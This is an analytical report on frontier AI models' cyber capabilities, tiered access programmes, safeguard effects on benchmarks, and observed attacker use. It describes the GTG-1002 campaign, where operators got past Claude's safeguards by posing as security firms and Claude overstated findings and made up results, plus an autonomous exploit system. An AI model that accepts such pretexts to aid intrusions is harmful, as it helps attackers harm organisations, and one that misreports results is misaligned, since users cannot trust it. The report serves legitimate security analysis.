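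On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies for each tier. It also reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with each tier's safeguards, giving it five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attacks from CyScenarioBench.

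| Access | Who qualifies | What users may do | Runs Opus 5.5 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Review code, patch known flaws, find flaws in their own source code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also carry out authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
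| Specialized | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Also test high-risk systems such as power grids | 67.6%, measured without safeguards |

The last figure comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 public runs at the first prompt and 46 of the Defense runs at some point. The other four Defense runs all succeeded. The same model scored 0%, 8% or 68% depending only on which requests Anthropic allowed. These percentages are for network attacks, so they can't be applied directly to vulnerability research, but filters can also lower the score on any test that asks for an exploit.

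### How much of the ability Anthropic restricts

Anthropic's tests suggest that its most capable models are much better than a public model at building exploits but no better at finding flaws. In one test, each model received entry points into open-source programs, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It had to find a flaw and get as far as it could towards an exploit. In a second test, the models had to write exploits for known Firefox flaws, again without the browser's sandbox.

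| Anthropic's tests | Claude Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in an open-source program | 79.4% of trials | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Gained control of the program's execution | 4 times | 13 times | 17 times |
| Built a working Firefox exploit | 131 of 250 trials | 221 of 250 | 245 of 250 |

Opus 5 is a safeguarded public model, and its users are also allowed to search source code for flaws. The first row is therefore good evidence that this component is public, especially since it comes from a company with a commercial reason to present its restricted model as better. But 80% may be close to the highest score any model can get on these programs, in which case the test would not show whether one model is better at searching than another. The test also doesn't measure false positives.

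Fable 5.1 is not in the table because its filters consistently intervened in the cyber tests, and Anthropic published no separate scores for it. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That conclusion applies to the tests it ran, which all asked for exploits or steps towards them, but it may not extend to finding flaws in source code, which Fable 5.1 does itself.

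### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's restricted programme, Daybreak, changes the model as well as the safeguards. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's filters, though the model keeps its trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives approved users separate models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to do security work and refuse less.

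OpenAI measured how often each version responded to requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because the model still refused them. A Blue user gains help with finding flaws, reviewing code and analysing malware, but very little help with the most sensitive exploit work.

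A model with a low completion rate may still have the ability to do the work. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns. OpenAI doesn't explain why a model that refuses 98% of advanced requests attempts these tasks. One possible reason is that a benchmark task looks like laboratory work, whereas one of the refused requests OpenAI published was for a tool to access protected data on a Mac.

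The next generation follows the same pattern. The public GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that in November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of Daybreak Red customers and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to the rest over the following weeks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, OpenAI's public and restricted models differ partly in ability, whereas Fable and Mythos differ only in permissions.

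News reports disagree on whether GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits or potential issues. UA.News reports working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA cites a similar account from CyberScoop, but also cites TechCrunch, which describes the 948 as "potential issues" for which OpenAI had prepared patches, at a cost of $1.2 million. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, while a potential issue may be a false positive. The cost is about $1,270 per item, which would be cheap for a working kernel exploit but expensive for an unconfirmed flaw.

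### The delayed GLM-5.3 weights

Z.ai also briefly restricted a model before publishing its weights. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would release the model in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on its safeguards. According to the German site KIberblick, the weights went up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on August 28, and Z.ai said it had delayed the release because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned.

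Z.ai reported these scores itself.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (confirming flaws with a crash) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building V8 exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 105 exploits | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 130 exploits | 247 |

ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher took it as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing open-weight risks.

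The delay gave defenders two weeks, but the safeguards seem to have offered little protection after that. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring. Irregular tested the released weights on 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service.

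Hardware is still an obstacle, since KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. But a criminal group can buy or rent the hardware without applying to anyone.

### Whose ability a score describes

CNA attributes the 83.8% score to Mythos 5, while KIberblick attributes it to Fable 5. Both labels are understandable because the two share a model. But Fable 5 routes risky cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so a reader who sees the score listed under Fable 5 would naturally but wrongly assume that any subscriber could get the same result.

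A score measured with safeguards off describes the model's ability, so it is the right figure for judging what approved users can do or what would happen if someone stole the weights. A tester has to use the public version with its safeguards on to measure what a member of the public can get with a plain request. That result is only a minimum, because a determined user may get further than a tester who asks once.

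Tests with safeguards on can understate a model's ability if readers mistake refusals for inability. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of its benchmarks. Counting each refusal as a failure would favour GLM-5.2, the open-weight model. Hacktron suspected that refusals had skewed its own comparison in the same way.

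It would help if testers reported how many attempts the safeguards blocked and how many of the rest succeeded. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 runs for Defense Access, and the other four succeeded. The 8% score alone would suggest a weak model, even though every failure was a blocked run.

The level of access also affects how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI measured 38.1% on ExploitBench for Opus 4.8 with its filters off, while Z.ai reports 54.4% for the open-weight GLM-5.3. Different groups ran the two tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if the order is right, GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's best models at building exploits and is still ahead of Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5.1's filters are triggered. For a person without special access, an open-weight model can therefore be the most capable one available for building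 exploits, even while it lags the closed models by months.

### Whether restriction gains time

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives software makers time to fix flaws in their products. That argument applies mainly to exploit building, where Mythos Preview had its largest lead. The time gained might be roughly 4 to 7 months, the lag AISI reported, though that lag may not hold for April's advance.

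The partners used the time to search for flaws. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws that they and Anthropic found had been rated high or critical, according to CNA. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher than its totals. But ETV Bharat notes that the partners' data came from 33 reports and that the organisations classified their findings differently, so the multiplier is little more than a guess.

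Finding flaws reduces the danger only if someone fixes them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. On its dashboard for open-source software, the number of patched flaws rose by 532 between May 22 and November 2, or about 3.2 a day. Another 4,458 reported flaws had no recorded patch, and at that rate they would take nearly four years to fix. This is not a forecast, because maintainers will not fix all of them and the rate may rise. But a few months' head start is clearly too short to fix the whole backlog, so it is useful mainly if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

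We can roughly estimate how long the head start lasted from the release of GLM-5.3. Its weights appeared 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits on ExploitGym, two-thirds of the 157 that Wang and colleagues recorded for Mythos Preview with the same time per task. The set-ups may differ, and nobody independent has confirmed Z.ai's figure. If it is about right, the restriction kept much of the ability to build exploits out of downloadable models for a little under five months, and the ability to build the hardest ones for longer.

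The main argument against restricting access is based on Vidoc's and AISLE's April tests. If public models can already spot the flaws, withholding a better model slows down the defenders who can't get it and does little to stop attackers. The argument is strong for finding flaws in source code, and Anthropic has largely accepted it by letting all Fable 5.1 users do that work. It is much weaker for exploits, since neither Vidoc nor AISLE built one.

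Other critics object to the limits on exploit building. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI's figure of 2.0% lends this some support. These researchers may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to test whether a defence works. Individual researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, however good their record.

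The block on compiled programs could also be a serious problem for specialists in medical devices and industrial equipment, the people Schneier and Lie thought Glasswing had overlooked. They often have to search a device for vulnerabilities without its maker's source code, and Fable 5.1 blocks that kind of search. They can apply for Defense Access, but Anthropic decides whether they get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new source of power, since access to models now affects which security firms can compete. Z.ai, which wants small security teams and open-source developers as customers, makes a similar complaint on their behalf.

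Both American companies have responded by widening access. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. Free scans mainly help with finding flaws, which was already the easiest component to get. A defender who needs an exploit but lacks approval can still download GLM-5.3, as an attacker can. Not having Mythos 5.1 probably makes little difference to that defender for simple targets, but a large one for well-defended targets such as browsers.

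## What attackers have been seen to do with available models

Tests of models like GLM-5.3 measure what an attacker could do with them. Evidence of how attackers actually use models comes from AI developers, who can examine their customers' requests, and from security companies, which investigate break-ins and sometimes find a criminal's server left open to the internet. Both have a partial view, because a developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's machines and an investigator may have only the files an intruder left behind.

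### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, almost seven months before it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code, which was generally available, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

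The group built a harness that connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools and kept track of each attack over several days. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding weak points, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data.

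People chose the targets and built the harness. They also had to approve the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter post, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between 1% and 14%, not counting the time spent building the harness. The shorter post applies the 80 to 90% figure to the whole campaign, a broader claim than the full report makes.

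Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Defenders have the same problem with false positives.

Some outside security researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, and complained that they could not check the claim. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their records. Anthropic calculated the percentage from the volume and timing of requests, which outsiders can't see. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the shorter post, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected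 version says thousands of requests, often several per second.

The campaign is good evidence that a capable group could use a public product for much of an intrusion, but it provides less evidence about vulnerability research. Anthropic writes that Claude discovered vulnerabilities in the targets' systems but does not say whether any were new to the software's makers. It also says the group relied little on advanced exploit development.

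### Google's sightings in 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) draws its evidence from misuse of Google's Gemini models and from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Its February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it or can fix it. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The tool's developer had written an unjustified exception into the code, which let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Fuzzers are poorly suited to finding logic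 flaws like this one.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. It based this on the script's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google did not think the model was Gemini. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google also considered Claude Mythos unlikely.

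These clues are strong evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the exception and asked a model to write the code. Counting such cases by style is also unreliable, since a careful attacker can delete the comments.

The group's plan may have failed anyway. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the attackers' own mistakes probably interfered with the exploit.

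Google had more direct evidence of what some state-backed groups asked models to do. One group asked Gemini to help find flaws in router software. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Others tried giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability reports, which would supply some of the knowledge about exploiting flaws that a general model lacks. These requests don't show whether the groups found a previously unknown flaw.

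In September, Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The same report described a thief who planned, built and ran a mass password theft in under six hours with an AI coding chatbot. AI agents scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed their own technical problems, and the thief obtained thousands of credentials.

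Google's assessment changed in November, after it found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) relays Google's description of the first observed attack in which an AI system discovered and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention. The vulnerabilities it discovered had already been patched. The system compared software before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, and built an exploit to use on machines without the patch. It started with roughly the information that ExploitBench gives a model.

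The models ran on the attacker's own hardware, so they were almost certainly open-weight and outside any developer's control. Google judged from the server's activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server is better evidence that someone built and ran such a system than of how often it worked.

| What Google reported | How it knew AI was involved | Main uncertainty |
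|---|---|---|
| State-backed groups researching flaws (May) | It observed their prompts | Whether they found anything new |
| A criminal group's zero-day exploit (May) | Style of the code, "high confidence" | Whether AI found the flaw or only wrote the script |
| Password theft in six hours (September) | The attacker's instructions to the agents | How much the attacker could have done without AI |
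| exploit_agent (November) | The system itself, on an exposed server | How many break-ins succeeded |

Only the second case involves a flaw that Google identified as previously unknown. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed issues, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

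The Redis claim about Kimi K3 came from researchers who published their work, and Redis already knew about the flaws it confirmed, so the claim is not evidence of what attackers have done with available models.

### How quickly attackers use known flaws

If AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, the time between a patch and the first attack, which Mandiant calls the time to exploit, should shrink. It is negative if attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's averages.

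| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average fell by 70 days, but 58 days of that drop came by 2023, when language models were still poor at building exploits, so AI can't explain most of it. The negative averages are also hard to interpret because they mix attacks made before a patch with attacks made after it. Suppose attackers exploit half of the flaws 10 days after the patch and half 20 days before it, for an average of −5 days. If the share exploited before the patch grows to 60%, the average drops to −8 days, even though nobody has become faster at exploiting patched flaws.

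Counts of exploited flaws better separate zero-day attacks from attacks on disclosed flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figures for zero-days. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure.

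| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already disclosed (calculated) | 2.5 | 7 |

The number of disclosed flaws exploited each month nearly tripled. That rise accounts for 4.5 of the 7.5 extra exploited flaws a month, or 60%. This is the pattern to expect if models are helping attackers read patches.

But Google is cautious about the cause. The summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) states that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. The report says only "It is possible" when discussing how quickly attackers use disclosed flaws, as quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). The monthly number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August,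 so attackers would have had many more to choose from even if none of them had used AI.

The number of zero-days exploited rose from eight to 11 a month. News reports called the change marginal, but at 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 130. SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) puts the annual totals for 2021 to 2025 between 76 and 98, with no clear trend. However, much of the increase came in August, when attackers exploited 22 zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged between nine and ten. Google has not said how many of the 22 involved AI.

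AI can also speed up attacks when only defenders use it. Hacktron's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. Nothing in Google's account indicates that the attackers used AI, and four days was not unusual by then, since the average had been five in 2023. Still, each flaw that defenders find and publish gives attackers a possible way into machines that haven't been patched. Google calls attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend, and warns that public records undercount these flaws because there is no standard label for them.

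### Why GPT-5.5 brought no visible catastrophe

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, soon after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics argued that Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release led to no cyber catastrophe.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 matched only the early version of Mythos Preview, not the one that Glasswing partners received. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had the default filters, which stopped it from building any exploits in ExploitGym. Filters can fail, as Anthropic's did against GTG-1002, but they still make its release a poor test of what would happen if everyone had the unfiltered model.

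It was also too early to tell when Epoch AI discussed the argument on June 11, less than 11 weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group. Mandiant investigated the six-hour password theft between April and June, and Google reported it on September 8. An attack using GPT-5.5 in May might easily have still been unknown in June, or known but not connected to AI. Google identified the criminals' zero-day exploit from comments in the code, and exploit_agent from a server that its operator had failed to secure.

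Defenders also benefited from AI in the same months. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Better defence could have prevented some of the damage that better attacks would have caused, and neither effect would be visible in a count of catastrophes.

How reassuring a quiet period is depends on how likely a visible catastrophe would have been in that time if the models were very dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models like GPT-5.5 are very dangerous, and a 10% chance that a very dangerous model would cause a visible catastrophe within ten weeks. After ten quiet weeks, the 50% falls only to 47% (0.45 / 0.95). After a longer quiet period, in which a very dangerous model would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible catastrophe, it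 would fall to 33% (0.25 / 0.75).

The sceptics' argument therefore gets stronger with time. The replies to it, late detection and missing traces, can explain almost any lack of reported attacks, so anyone who relies on them should say what they would expect to see if the danger were real. Epoch AI partly does this by predicting that, if everyone had capabilities like those of Mythos, successful attacks would increase greatly unless software makers patched much faster. Google's figures up to August are consistent with a mild version of that prediction, though nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 contributed.

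Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Most attackers already have far more known flaws than they use, so finding new ones probably isn't what limits them, and a better bug-finder might not lead to many more attacks.

### Access and skill

Being able to download an open-weight model doesn't make someone able to find vulnerabilities with it. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". It suggested that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out similar attacks, but its evidence came from an experienced group. Townsend's September article (2026) has a stronger headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The Google report it covers describes attackers whom Google happened to catch, and it can't show how much worse the same people would have done without AI.

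Google names the cost of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid paying by stealing access to other people's accounts. Rediff reports cases in which this led to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day.

Attackers also need skill, which is harder to steal. The criminals in Google's May report had a script to exploit a real flaw but seem to have made mistakes in using it. GTG-1002's operators had to recognise when passwords Claude reported didn't work. Most of the people who got good results from public models in the tests were professionals. Provos had written the faulty OpenBSD code himself, and Winfunc had built several versions of its harness.

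None of these tests or sightings is a controlled study of how much a public model helps a beginner. Such a study would randomly assign people with little security training to work with or without the model, give them the same software and time, and count the real flaws and false alarms each group reported. A third group, of experts with the model, would show how much skill still matters. The closest evidence is the exploit that Anthropic engineers without formal security training got overnight from Mythos Preview, but they were using a restricted model at the company that built it, and there was no comparison group.

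Checking the results may be the hardest part for a beginner. Clearbluejar picked out the one real defect among Gemma's 30 findings by reading the source code, which a beginner with the same free model might not be able to do.
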